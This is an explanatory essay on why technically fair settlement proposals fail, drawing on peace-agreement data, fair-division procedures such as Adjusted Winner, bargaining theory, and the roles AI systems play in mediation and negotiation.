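# Why fair settlement proposals fail, and how AI mediators should be evaluated

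## Settlements, mediators and AI assistants

A settlement proposal is a set of terms offered to the parties in a dispute as a way to end it. Divorcing couples, striking unions and governments at war all receive them. The author may be one of the parties, both together, or an outsider with no stake in the dispute.

Economists and mathematicians have devised formal criteria for judging whether a settlement's terms are fair. One criterion requires that both sides gain equally compared with having no deal. A proposal that meets such a criterion is technically fair, whatever the parties think of it. A proposal is acceptable if every party whose consent it needs prefers it to no deal. A technically fair proposal can be unacceptable because one party may believe it would do better by continuing to fight. Much of the evidence on how settlements fail comes from wars, because researchers keep large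 collections of peace agreements and track what becomes of them.

### Peace agreements and mediators

In a peace agreement, parties to an armed conflict commit themselves to terms for stopping, limiting or resolving it. The University of Edinburgh maintains PA-X, a database of these agreements. Its tenth version, released in April 2026, holds 2,257 agreements from more than 170 peace processes since 1990, according to *Ending wars or making deals?* (Wise and Farquhar, 2026). *Changing Peacemaking Practice* (Badanjak, Wise and colleagues) reports that most of them concern conflicts within states.

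Newspapers call any of these agreements a peace deal, but they vary widely in how much they try to settle. A ceasefire stops the shooting and may do nothing else. A process agreement sets out how the parties will negotiate. A partial agreement settles some of the issues they are fighting over, and a comprehensive agreement tries to settle all the main ones. PeaceRep, the research group behind PA-X, finds that recent agreements are shorter than earlier ones and have fewer provisions on human rights and democratic transition.

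A mediator helps the parties reach an agreement but cannot impose one. A judge can, and so can an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose ruling (the "award") the parties agree in advance to obey. This difference affects what an AI system may be allowed to do. On 22 April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award because the arbitrator had delegated his reasoning to AI; every legal citation in the award was fake. In a presentation to Ontario dispute-resolution professionals, Morga Bello (2026) concluded that AI may assist but must not decide. That rule is easy to apply to an arbitrator, but a mediator decides nothing, so a bad AI draft used in mediation binds nobody until the parties sign it. The draft can still mislead them, and Morga Bello also asked mediators whether they could defend every citation in their reports.

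Mediators have some power over the parties. In 2025 the United States used trade agreements to induce Thailand and Cambodia to negotiate. Norway has used much less leverage in Venezuela, where its role is called facilitation (Tombe, Berlin and Sisk, 2025, *Peacemaking in Crisis*). But the parties can walk out on either kind of mediator. Unlike a court ruling, which takes effect even if the loser hates it, a mediator's proposal takes effect only if the parties consent, however fair it is.

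### Where proposals fail

Settlement proposals can fail as early as the negotiations, when the parties reject the terms or refuse to talk. Tombe and colleagues list several such failures over Ukraine: attempts in 2022 through the channels of the earlier Minsk agreements, a mission by African leaders in 2023, and Swiss diplomacy in 2024. In Sudan, the warring parties refused to join negotiations on rules for protecting civilians, even though the Geneva Conventions oblige them to protect civilians. Yemen came much closer to a settlement. The United Nations mediated a truce in April 2022, and Saudi and Houthi delegations visited each other's capitals in 2023. Late that year the UN envoy reported commitments to a nationwide ceasefire, but the conflict then escalated in the Red Sea.

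Negotiators may also agree on a text that the people who must ratify it reject. The standard example is Colombia, where the government and the FARC, a guerrilla army, concluded an accord in 2016. The government put it to a plebiscite on 2 October, and 50.2 percent voted "No". According to Americas Quarterly, opponents objected mainly to how the accord would judge and punish FARC members and to the ten seats in Congress it guaranteed to FARC leaders. The two sides then renegotiated the accord and included most of the opposition's demands. From early 2017, roughly 13,000 fighters came out to disarm.

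Even after an agreement is ratified, leaders often fail to carry it out because doing so would hurt them politically or because they have lost support at home. This also nearly happened in Colombia, where Iván Duque won the presidency in 2018 by rallying voters against the accord. Madhav Joshi, who studies peace agreements at the University of Notre Dame, credits heavy international involvement with stopping Duque from abandoning it.

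Finally, an agreement may collapse after the parties have carried out part of it. *Preventing Renewed Conflict in Colombia*, a 2026 report from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that almost half of the Colombian accord's commitments may miss their fifteen-year schedule, and that a breakdown in security guarantees for former fighters could cause the accord to collapse. A peace process can continue after a collapse, however. *How to Prevent Civil War Recurrence* traces fourteen processes, including those in Burundi, Liberia and Sierra Leone, that relapsed, often several times, before large-scale violence stopped.

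These four failures are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. Better terms for the FARC's commanders would not have helped the plebiscite pass, and might well have widened the margin of defeat. An agreement that nobody implements may have had good terms but no one to enforce them.

### How often agreements fail

Published estimates run from a quarter to a half, and most of the spread comes from what each researcher counted.

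Joshi's figure, the newest, is that nearly four in ten peace agreements over the past fifty years failed within five years of signing. Stowe reports it in *International partners boost peace agreement success, Notre Dame study finds*, an April 2026 university news release that does not define "failed." The University of Birmingham's *Learning from Failure* reports that one third of internal conflicts recur within five years of an accord. In an older count, Andrew Mack found that renewed violence followed 32 percent of the peace agreements signed between 1950 and 2004, and that violence resumed more often after ceasefires.

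Quinn and Sharif (2022), in *Patterns of Armed Conflict Recurrence among Peace Agreement Signatories*, found a much higher success rate, with three out of four agreements in their study keeping the peace. But they included only comprehensive agreements, which leaves out ceasefires and partial deals, and they checked only whether the *signatories* went back to fighting each other. If a government makes peace with one rebel group and a second group that never signed restarts the war, their study would count the agreement as having held, even though a count of wars would record a recurrence.

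The length of the observation window also affects which settlements count as failures. Quinn and Sharif found that in wars over control of the central government, fighting between signatories most often resumes in the first year. In wars over territory, it most often resumes after more than five years, so a five-year window misses the typical failure of a territorial settlement. Failures may also be brief, since most of the countries in their study that relapsed were at peace again within a year.

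Tombe and colleagues trace the claim that half of all civil wars restart within five years to estimates from the early 2000s by the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler. Collier and Hoeffler revised those estimates sharply downwards within a few years, and other researchers criticised the measures as unreliable and the definition of recurrence as loose. Palik (2025), in *Costly Concessions*, still gives one half as the established finding. Even if that figure were correct, it would not measure how often agreements fail, because it includes wars that ended without one. The evidence suggests that somewhere between a quarter and two fifths of signed agreements fail.

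All these rates cover only signed agreements, so they leave out proposals that failed during negotiation, which may be the majority. Tombe and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 46.3 percent of rebel groups ever negotiated with the government. Measures based on violence also miss cases where the parties break their promises without fighting. If two signatories keep the peace but ignore half of what they promised, Quinn and Sharif count the agreement as a success.

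### The eight wars of 2025

In February 2026 the White House claimed that President Trump had ended eight long-standing conflicts. Wise and Farquhar checked the list against PA-X, which includes only agreements with a published text, and found written agreements from 2025 for four of the eight.

| Conflict | Agreements of 2025 in PA-X | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Armenia and Azerbaijan | A joint declaration in August, classed as a process agreement | Borders and transport links, left to later talks |
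| DR Congo and Rwanda | Treaties between the two states, plus a separate Doha track with the M23 rebels | A political settlement with M23, which holds the territory |
| Israel and Hamas | Four, none of them a substantive framework | Palestinian statehood and power-sharing |
| Thailand and Cambodia | Five, all ceasefires or related to ceasefires | Sovereignty over the disputed land |
| India and Pakistan | None; a ceasefire in May with no published text | The underlying grievances |
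| Israel and Iran | None; a ceasefire announced on social media in June | Renewed war: US and Israeli air strikes in February 2026 |
| Egypt and Ethiopia | None | A worsening dispute over Nile dams, which had never been a war |
| Kosovo and Serbia | None; the latest entry dates from 2023 | Serbia's recognition of Kosovo |

Wise and Farquhar conclude that US mediation ended none of these conflicts. PA-X is a somewhat crude basis for that conclusion, because a database of texts records what parties promised each other and cannot by itself show whether the fighting stopped. It also omits real ceasefires whose terms stayed secret, and Wise and Farquhar concede that the White House was right to say that some of those parties had reached agreements. A ceasefire that holds for six months may save many lives. Still, the claim was that the wars had ended, and the content of the texts undermines it.

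Congo and Rwanda signed treaties on trade and mineral resources, but these did not bring peace to the eastern Congo. M23 was not a party to them, and its own talks in Doha had reached only a partial agreement by late 2025. In the dispute between Armenia and Azerbaijan, Azerbaijan's 2023 offensive had settled the main question by force, dissolving the enclave of Nagorno-Karabakh, before the two countries held their ceremony at the White House. In the Gaza talks, a more ambitious title did not mean more detailed contents. The January 2025 document on exchanging hostages and prisoners was the most detailed of the four, whereas October's Trump Declaration for Enduring Peace and Prosperity had no provisions on prisoner release.

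Mediators would score highly for 2025 if they were judged by signed agreements. This measure has the same problem when the mediator, or the mediator's assistant, is software.

### What AI does in negotiations

AI systems now take part in disputes in several roles, and the standard for doing well differs by role. The simplest role is advising one party. Kirill Dmitriev, the Kremlin's special representative and head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund, described this use at the AI Journey conference in Moscow in November 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *У Путіна зізналися, що користуються ШІ для підготовки до переговорів з Україною* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relied on the news outlet Astra, states that he uses neural networks to prepare for peace talks with Ukraine. He said one can ask the system how to make an agreement reflect Russia's position more fully and how to argue Russia's concerns more persuasively.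 He did not name the model. According to RBC's *Дмитриев оценил, можно ли писать международные соглашения с помощью ИИ* (2026), a Russian account of the same remarks, he also said AI can draft a diplomatic agreement, and urged people to check its answers and keep a human in control.

An official praising AI at an AI conference is weak evidence of how much it shapes Russia's actual proposals. Still, it is revealing that he says he asks AI for terms that suit Moscow better. A competent adviser could also help assess whether Kyiv would sign them, if someone asked. AI already commonly plays a more modest role in civil disputes. The Resolution Systems Institute's *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* (alternative dispute resolution, or settling cases out of court) describes how people without lawyers can have AI write their demand letters and fill in their forms.

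An AI adviser can work for the mediator instead. The fullest recent survey of this role is *AI and the Future of Mediation*, a 2026 report by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It draws on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. The mediators felt the most pressure from the number of actors in modern conflicts and from fragmented information, so the report proposes using AI to pull information together, translate, explore scenarios before and during talks, and monitor compliance after a deal. Participants worried about trust, confidentiality and the risk that a system would misrepresent what a party had said. Atalan and colleagues want the mediator to keep control of the process. They recommend starting with a pilot tool for simulating scenarios, and building evaluations specific to mediation.

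Everyday practice looks even more cautious. *MedAItion*, in Mediation Magazine, reports interviews in which mediators used AI almost entirely to prepare and hardly ever during a session. Busy employment mediators in southern California use it to summarise the parties' briefs, but a summary can anchor the mediator on one reading of the case before anyone has spoken.

An AI mediator, by contrast, addresses all the parties itself. Bergen and Kraus, in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built one from a series of language-model modules for pre-mediation, the stage before the parties sit down together. Hale, Kim and colleagues, in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, had a GPT model intervene in ongoing disputes. It detected signals such as frustration and intervened more often when frustration was high. An AI mediator has obligations to both sides, so it fails if it helps one get a better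 bargain at the other's expense, as a party's adviser would.

The last role is in large-group deliberation, where the participants may be citizens with no dispute to settle. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, examine a language-model system designed to help people with diverse views find common ground. They hope such tools can ease an old tension in democratic theory among broad participation, serious discussion and political equality. The word "mediation" in their title can cause confusion with peace talks. A deliberation tool gathers endorsement, a participant's stated approval of a text, and giving it does not require the participant to give up territory, weapons or money.

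## Technical fairness: what it guarantees and what it assumes

The criteria for technical fairness come from the study of fair division, the problem of sharing things among people who value them differently. Researchers mainly use four, and anyone who knows how much each party values each issue can calculate whether a proposal meets them.

### Four criteria

A division is proportional if each party receives at least its due fraction of the total, by its own valuation. It is envy-free if no party would rather have another's share. When two parties with equal claims divide everything between them, each is due half, and the two criteria are equivalent because a party that values its own share at half or more must value the other's at half or less. With three parties, a division can be proportional but not envy-free, because a party can value its own share at a third of the total and still envy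 another party whose share it values at half.

A division is equitable if the parties are equally satisfied, meaning each gets the same fraction of what it wanted. If one spouse gets 80 percent of what she wanted and the other gets 55 percent, neither would swap shares, but the division is not equitable. A division is efficient if no alternative would leave one party better off and nobody worse off. Efficiency alone is a weak test, since a 90/10 split of a sum of money passes it.

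### Adjusted Winner at Camp David

Adjusted Winner, a procedure for two parties, meets all four criteria if both report their preferences honestly. The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor devised it in the 1990s. In *Camp David*, Brams and Togman (1996) applied it retrospectively to the agreement that Egypt and Israel reached in September 1978 at talks President Carter hosted.

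The procedure starts with a list of issues. Each side privately spreads 100 points over the list to show how much it cares about getting its way on each one. Egypt and Israel never did this, so the researchers assigned the points for them. According to Peterson (1996), in *Formulas for fairness*, they worked from political reports of the 1970s. A set of mathematics exercises, Florida International University's *MGF 1107/ Classroom examples/ Chapter 13*, reproduces the points:

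| Issue | Israel | Egypt | Initial winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sinai Peninsula | 35 | 55 | Egypt |
| Diplomatic recognition of Israel | 10 | 5 | Israel |
| The West Bank and Gaza | 20 | 10 | Israel |
| Formal linkage of the accords to Palestinian autonomy | 10 | 5 | Israel |
| Israeli recognition of Palestinian rights | 5 | 20 | Egypt |
| Jerusalem | 20 | 5 | Israel |

A mediator first gives each issue to the side that put more points on it. Israel gets its way on four issues, worth 60 of its points. Egypt gets its way on the Sinai and Palestinian rights, worth 75 of its points. Egypt is ahead, so the mediator has to move something from Egypt to Israel.

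To decide what to move, the mediator takes each issue that Egypt has won and divides Egypt's points by Israel's. The Sinai gives 55/35, or about 1.57, and Palestinian rights give 20/5, or 4. In other words, raising Israel's score by one point costs Egypt 1.57 points if the concession comes out of the Sinai and 4 points if it comes out of Palestinian rights. The mediator starts with the lowest ratio, which keeps the result efficient. Moving the whole of the Sinai would overshoot, leaving Egypt with 20 points and Israel with 95, so the mediator moves only the fraction p that makes the totals equal:

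75 − 55p = 60 + 35p

The solution is p = 1/6. Egypt gives up about 9.2 points, Israel gains about 5.8, and both finish with 65.8. Each side values the other's share at 34.2, so neither envies the other. Splitting every issue evenly would have given each side 50. The additional 15.8 points are joint gains, which come from each side yielding on the issues that matter less to it.

Brams and Togman conclude that the real agreement matched this result quite well, and that the procedure could have produced it faster and with less of a crisis. The match is weak evidence, because the people who estimated the points knew how the talks had ended. It is also hard to say what treaty terms would give Israel a sixth of the Sinai. Under the 1979 treaty Egypt recovered the entire peninsula but accepted limits on the forces it could keep there, so the agreement matches only if those limits count as Israel's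 sixth.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee applies to the points the parties announce, which need not be their real ones. If Israel had learned Egypt's points exactly, it could have announced 54 points for the Sinai, 17 for Palestinian rights, and one point more than Egypt on each of the other four issues. It would still have won those four, but they would have been worth only 29 of its announced points, so the adjustment would have given it 42 percent of the Sinai. Israel's real score would have risen to 74.8, and Egypt's would have fallen to 51.8.

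Brams replies that this is dangerous without exact knowledge of the other side's preferences. Pacific Standard reports his example, in which Israel guesses that Egypt cares a great deal about the Sinai and little about Palestinian rights, and moves 15 of its own points from the Sinai to Palestinian rights. The guess is wrong, and the two sides tie on Palestinian rights at 20 points each. Working through the example shows that Israel gets three-eighths of the Palestinian rights issue, which it hardly cares about, and none of the Sinai. Measured by its true preferences, Israel scores 61.9, about four points less than if it had been honest.

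When both sides lie, both can lose badly. New York University's *Adjusted Winner*, a website drawn from Brams and Taylor's books, gives an example in which Carol values a Matisse at 75 points and a Picasso at 25, while Bob values them the other way round. If both are honest, each gets their favourite painting. If only Carol lies, announcing 26 for the Matisse and 74 for the Picasso, she gets 83.3 real points and Bob gets 50. But if Bob also lies, announcing 74 for the Matisse and 26 for the Picasso, each gets the painting they like less, worth 25 points to them. An honest party always gets at least half, but according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, no known procedure combines envy-freeness, efficiency and equitability with a guarantee of truthful reports.

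Adjusted Winner also treats the parties as equally entitled. Israel had captured the Sinai in 1967, but the arithmetic would be the same if it had owned the land for centuries. A government could seize something its opponent values, and the opponent would then have to use points to get it back. Researchers have designed variants for unequal entitlements, but someone must first decide how unequal the entitlements are.

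Any issue on the list may turn out to be the one that needs splitting, and nobody knows which until both parties have assigned their points. Bredereck, Briman and colleagues (2026), in *Adjusted Winner*, consider this often unrealistic and suggest selling items instead. In their example, a couple divide a watch, four artworks and a designer bag, and the standard procedure would have them split the watch. If they sell it and share the proceeds, each gets 52 points, slightly less than the 52.8 each would get if the watch could be split without damage. However, the paper also proves that an envy-free result does not always exist under its rules.

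The points must also be additive, meaning that winning one issue must not change the value of another. Camp David probably violated this condition, because Israel valued the Sinai partly as a buffer against an Egyptian attack, and a buffer matters less once Egypt has made peace. The parties must also agree in advance on what the issues are and what winning each one would mean. New York University expects "a good deal of hard bargaining" over this, and in many disputes that bargaining is most of the negotiation.

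The guarantee fails with three parties. In an example from New York University with three people and three items, only one division is both efficient and equitable. It gives each person 40 of their own points, but Ann values Bob's item at 50, so she envies him. This limits the procedure's use in wars with several armed groups.

The scores also leave out what each side would have without a deal. In 1978 Israel already held the Sinai, the West Bank, Gaza and Jerusalem, and it had not conceded linkage or Palestinian rights. By the points in the table, that situation was worth 90 to Israel, while the technically fair settlement was worth 65.8. Israel presumably signed because it valued peace with Egypt, which is not one of the six issues.

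Finally, the calculation assumes that the result is binding. Schneider and Krämer (2004), in *The Limitations of Fair Division*, identify several unstated rules behind such procedures: bargaining lasts one round, it costs nothing, and nobody can renegotiate afterwards.

### Different principles, different divisions

Even if all these assumptions hold, people may disagree about which principle of fairness to apply. Suppose that Ruth and Daniel are closing a business with $120,000 in the bank. Ruth put in three-quarters of the capital. She has debts of $20,000, and Daniel has debts of $60,000. If they went to court, Ruth would expect to get $50,000 and Daniel $10,000, with the rest going to lawyers.

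| Principle | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Proportion to contribution | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Proportion to need, measured by debts | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Nash bargaining solution | $80,000 | $40,000 |

The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If Ruth gets x thousand dollars, she gains x − 50 and Daniel gains 110 − x. Assuming that both value every dollar equally, the product is largest, at 900, when x is 80 and each gains 30. An equal split gives a product of 500.

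Ruth would refuse the division based on need, since she could do better in court. The Nash solution avoids that problem, but it gives Ruth more money because she has the stronger legal position, and Daniel may not see why that is fair. Adjusted Winner cannot settle the question, because with only one item to divide, each of them puts all 100 points on it and the procedure splits it in half. A mediator who presents any of these four divisions as *the* fair proposal has chosen a principle for the parties.

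### Whether people find the results fair

Users of fair-division software disagree about principles in much the same way. In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, Lee and Baykal (2017) had 55 people at Carnegie Mellon University, in groups of two to five, divide rent, chores, snacks or credit for a game using Spliddit, a website whose algorithms provably satisfy criteria such as envy-freeness. Each person entered preferences alone, saw the result and rated its fairness on a seven-point scale. The average rating was about 5, but 30 percent of participants rated their own outcome 4 or less, and 36 percent did so for the group's outcome. Lee and Baykal describe ratings of 4 or less as "less than fair", but 4 is the midpoint of the scale, so some of these participants may have been neutral.

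In interviews, about two-thirds of the participants considered an even distribution essential, even when the algorithm had satisfied everyone's stated preferences. One who had received more than the others said "it's nice that I got more I guess, but it's also not fair". Some would have given things up to someone with a good reason to want them, but Spliddit could not account for that. Others struggled to express their preferences as numbers. A participant who claimed they would rather cook ten times than dust once could skew the result for the whole group.

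Lee and Baykal then ran an experiment in which 103 people divided chores in a kitchen laboratory and then did them. Sixteen groups used Spliddit, and 17 had up to ten minutes to discuss who would do what. People rated their own assignments at 4.76 on average when Spliddit had made them and at 6 after a discussion. Their average ratings of the group's outcome were 4 and 6. Some people in the discussion groups accepted an unpleasant chore as fair because they had volunteered for it.

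These participants were strangers with little at stake and no quarrel with each other. Discussion may work much worse between people who can hardly stand each other. Even in the friendly setting of the first study, about a quarter of participants saw Spliddit as a useful go-between in awkward situations.

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, combined the algorithm with discussion. They had 71 people in 23 groups divide food they could take home. Participants rated the division when they first saw it, after an explanation that showed everyone's points, and after a chance to change it, first individually and then as a group.

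The explanation had mixed effects. Some people had pitied a neighbour for the item he got, then learned that he had wanted it and raised their ratings. Others learned that they had scored far below the rest of the group. The algorithm maximised the product of everyone's points, an approach related to Nash's. One participant objected that he would rather narrow the gap between people, even if that lowered the scores.

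Once they could adjust the division, all the groups considered it fair, although only 22 percent of them changed anything. Many participants had tried alternatives and found nothing better. Every group went through the stages in the same order, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having control from the effect of talking. It suggests that people may accept a computed division more readily if they are free to reject it. The scores could also discourage changes that participants wanted. In one group, a participant wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more, and the recipient agreed. A third person pointed out that the gift would lower the giver's score, and the group left the division as it was.

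### When players can deviate

Schneider and Krämer examined what happens when people can break the rules. At the University of Konstanz, 119 participants divided a pen, a lighter and a mug with a partner they didn't know was fictitious. Some used divide-and-choose, in which one person makes two piles and the other picks one. The rest used procedures based on the mathematician Bronisław Knaster's work. One of these, adjusted Knaster, resembles Adjusted Winner, except that the player who is ahead pays compensation instead of splitting an item. If one player wins items worth 73 points and the other wins items worth 61, the leader pays the equivalent of 6 points. In the other, proportional Knaster, each player pays the partner half the price of the items they receive.

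Participants could see their partner's points, and many who owed compensation could keep it. Under adjusted Knaster, 85 percent of those who had already written down their own points changed them after seeing their partner's, and 67 percent of those who could withhold compensation did so. Schneider and Krämer estimate that if the rules had been binding, both sides would have received at least half of the money's worth in 75 percent of the adjusted Knaster divisions, compared with 18 percent in practice. The two sides' combined score fell from about 70 to about 54, no better than under divide-and-choose.

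The comparison is imperfect because the figures for binding rules are estimates of what would have happened, and some participants may have guessed that they were cheating nobody. Participants also earned more under the sophisticated adjusted Knaster procedure, an average of 20 marks compared with 13 under divide-and-choose. But that average counts only the real players, who kept money that they owed to imaginary ones. The same temptation would arise in a real settlement whenever one side has already received its share and still owes something in return.

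### The case for fair division

Defenders of these procedures can also cite Schneider and Krämer's experiment. Of the 108 participants with a clear favourite, 64 preferred adjusted Knaster, 30 divide-and-choose and 14 proportional Knaster. Participants answered before learning that anyone could withhold compensation, so they were in effect choosing among binding procedures. Defenders can therefore argue that the formula is sound and that the remedy for cheating is enforcement.

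Manipulation does not always ruin the outcome. In *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi, 2018), 131 people divided virtual cakes with computer players that always answered honestly. The participants misreported their preferences at least half the time. Even so, the procedures designed to be envy-free produced envy in only 7 to 28 percent of cases, compared with more than half for procedures that guarantee only proportionality. More than 80 percent of participants considered the envy-free procedures fair, while fewer than half considered the others fair. Because the computer players were honest, this was an easier test than the case of Bob and Carol, who both lied.

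The earlier experiments that Kyropoulou and colleagues review had mixed results. In one, Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin found that simple methods such as taking turns produced fairer allocations than Adjusted Winner and three other provably fair procedures. In others, people tried to manipulate Adjusted Winner and similar procedures but still reached much more efficient outcomes than people using simple auctions, who often missed available deals.

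Finding such deals may be what these procedures do best. Peterson describes a New York divorce in which the court, aiming at an equal division, ordered the wife to sell the Paris apartment she had lived in for more than 25 years and share the proceeds. She faced looking for a new home at 70. Using points the couple might plausibly have assigned, Adjusted Winner gives her the apartment and most of the cash and him nearly everything else, and each scores 60.5 points. The court had divided the apartment's price equally, but the apartment was worth far more to her than to him.

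Similar trades are available in diplomacy. When New York University applies the procedure to points that the decision analyst Howard Raiffa published for the Panama Canal negotiations, the United States and Panama get 66 points each. In a 2010 Big Think interview, *The Fairest Way to Cut Cake*, Brams said most disputants can get between two-thirds and three-quarters of what they want, because they want different things. He considers it naive to simply advise negotiators to communicate openly, since they have strong incentives to exaggerate. He said people had used the method in a few real disputes, but he didn't name any.

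A mediator could use these procedures to look for trades without treating the result as final. Lee and Baykal suggest letting groups start their discussion from the algorithm's division, but warn that it could anchor them and bias their decision.

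## Acceptability and ripeness: when a fair proposal is worse than no deal

Adjusted Winner uses what each party wants but does not account for what each would have if the talks failed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) built a model of bargaining between states around that fallback. Because war is destructive, two governments that can roughly foresee how it would end should both do better by agreeing to that outcome without fighting. Fearon asked what prevents such agreements.

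### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A has a 0.7 chance of winning all of it, B has a 0.3 chance, and each side suffers losses equivalent to 0.1 of the territory. Fighting is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B. A will refuse any settlement that gives it less than 0.6, and B will refuse any that gives A more than 0.8, because B would then get less than 0.2. Any division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both sides than war, and these divisions make up the bargaining range.

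An equal split is proportional and envy-free, but it falls outside the range because A would do better by fighting. A would accept half only if war cost it at least 0.2. A division that gives both sides equal gains over war falls inside the range, giving A 0.7 and leaving each side 0.1 better off. Whether a technically fair proposal is acceptable therefore depends on whether the fairness criterion accounts for what happens without a deal.

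In general, if A wins with probability p and the two sides' losses from fighting are c_A and c_B, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the sum of those losses, so there is room for a deal whenever fighting would cause any. But the losses are measured relative to the stakes, and the same casualties count for less when a government believes its survival is at issue. The range therefore tends to be narrowest in the disputes that matter most to the parties.

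Fearon makes three assumptions. Both sides know that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Neither would rather toss a coin for everything than take half for certain. And the parties can divide the stakes as finely as they like. The last assumption looks doubtful for a throne or a holy city, but Fearon answers that governments can usually pay compensation or link one issue to another. A quarrel over which prince should rule Spain led to the Franco-Prussian War, and in principle the two candidates could have taken turns. He says convention and domestic politics made this unthinkable.

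The model also treats each state as a single actor that bears its own costs. Fearon thinks leaders who profit from wars while others die in them are an important cause of war, but he leaves them out.

### Why parties refuse deals inside the range

If a bargaining range always exists, rational parties need some other reason to fight. One reason is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot credibly promise to keep a deal once power has shifted. The other is private information, which can cause a party to refuse a deal in two ways.

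The parties may disagree about who would win. Suppose B puts its own chance of victory at 0.6, when it is really 0.3. B now expects 0.5 from fighting and will not let A have more than 0.5, but A still insists on 0.6, so no proposal can satisfy both. This happens whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs of war. Here they add up to 1.3, and the limit is 1.2. Just before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had told them.

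Parties can also go to war when they agree about their relative strength. Suppose A knows that its chance of winning is 0.7 but does not know how much B minds fighting. A thinks there is a three-in-four chance that B is weary and counts the harm of war as 0.2, and a one-in-four chance that B is determined and counts it as 0.1. A weary B would let A have 0.9, and a determined B only 0.8. If A demands 0.8, it gets 0.8 for certain. If it demands 0.9, it gets 0.9 three times out of four and otherwise a war worth 0.6 to it, an average of 0.825. A therefore does better by demanding 0.9, despite the one-in-four risk of a war that leaves both sides worse off.

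A would learn nothing by asking B whether it would fight, because B would claim to be determined even if it were weary. To be believed, B has to do something a weary state would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and that can itself bring war closer.

Fearon's main example is July 1914. On 18 July the German secretary of state wrote that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". When Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador three days later that his government would not tolerate military action against Serbia, his sincere warning looked just like the expected bluff. Germany's chancellor concealed how firmly he was backing Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, and Britain may have delayed its own stronger warning as a result. Fearon acknowledges that the example is disputable, since some historians think German leaders wanted the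 war.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

A mediator might hope to get round this problem by asking each side for its true limit in confidence and announcing a deal whenever the limits overlap. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this cannot always work. They considered one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. No procedure can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does, if all of these conditions hold:

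- Each party knows its own valuation but not the other's, and the two valuations are independent.
- Each valuation could lie anywhere in a known interval, and the two intervals overlap, so a worthwhile sale may or may not exist.
- Both parties are risk-neutral.
- Either party can stay out if, knowing its own valuation, it expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider contributes money.

A seller who would accept $40 can gain by claiming to need $50, and a buyer can gain by understating what they would pay. A procedure that makes honesty worthwhile has to reward both of them, and the gains from the sale are too small to cover both rewards.

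Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Each party writes down a price, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the midpoint. When both play their best strategies, a seller who values the object at $40 asks for $51.67, and a buyer who values it at $60 offers $48.33. They part without a deal, although both would have gained from a sale at $50. A sale takes place only if the buyer values the object at least $25 more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure produces larger gains on average in this case, unless an outsider pays a subsidy. This procedure still misses 44 percent of the worthwhile sales, but those are the sales with the least to gain, so they account for only 16 percent of the possible gains.

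The theorem covers confidential mediation, whether by a person or a computer program, because a broker who collects private reports can reproduce the outcome of any bargaining procedure but cannot do better than the best of them.

How well the theorem explains real disputes depends on whether they meet its conditions. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, stresses that the gains from trade must be uncertain, and notes that many negotiations, such as those over labour contracts, cover several issues at once. If everyone knows that the buyer values the object more, a well-chosen fixed price can work. The example of the weary or determined B is this easier case. Both sides know that A's chance of winning is 0.7, so a mediator who proposed giving A 0.7 would offer both more than they could expect from war, whatever B's costs. A might still refuse, because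 turning down a mediator does not immediately start a war, and A may hope to get 0.9 by waiting.

Military secrets violate another of the theorem's conditions, that the two sides' valuations are independent. If Japan's army is better than Russia thinks, that changes what both countries can expect from a war. The theorem therefore describes the sale of a house better than a war. Mediators in either setting can still learn from it that a promise of confidentiality does not by itself make honesty the best strategy for the parties.

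### A bargaining range between two publics

Researchers can't directly observe a government's true limits, but they can ask its citizens what they would accept. Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, surveyed 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis between March and May 2022. Each possible agreement covered eight issues, including settlements, statehood, Jerusalem, prisoners and water. On each issue, it either kept the existing arrangement or changed it in one specified way, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible agreements.

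Each respondent ranked eight agreements and then placed a ninth card, the status quo, among them. The researchers used these rankings to estimate how much each change was worth to the average Israeli and the average Palestinian, then added up the values for each of the 256 agreements. Both publics preferred 55 of them to the status quo.

All 55 include Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, the change Israelis valued most. The researchers used the Nash bargaining solution to look for the agreement with the largest joint gains. It combines recognition with free movement between Israel and the Palestinian territories, unrestricted access to holy sites, and the release of an agreed number of prisoners. Settlement building would continue, although Palestinians most wanted a freeze. Military jurisdiction, the status of Jerusalem and the division of water would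 also stay the same.

Some of the 55 agreements share the gains about equally. One of these combines recognition with an independent Palestinian state and a division of water by population. On average, both publics prefer an agreement with recognition, free movement and access to holy sites. An agreement can therefore divide the gains equally even when another available agreement is better for both sides. Judging whether gains are equal requires a common scale for Israeli and Palestinian satisfaction, which Cavatorta and colleagues had to assume. The count of 55 does not depend on that assumption.

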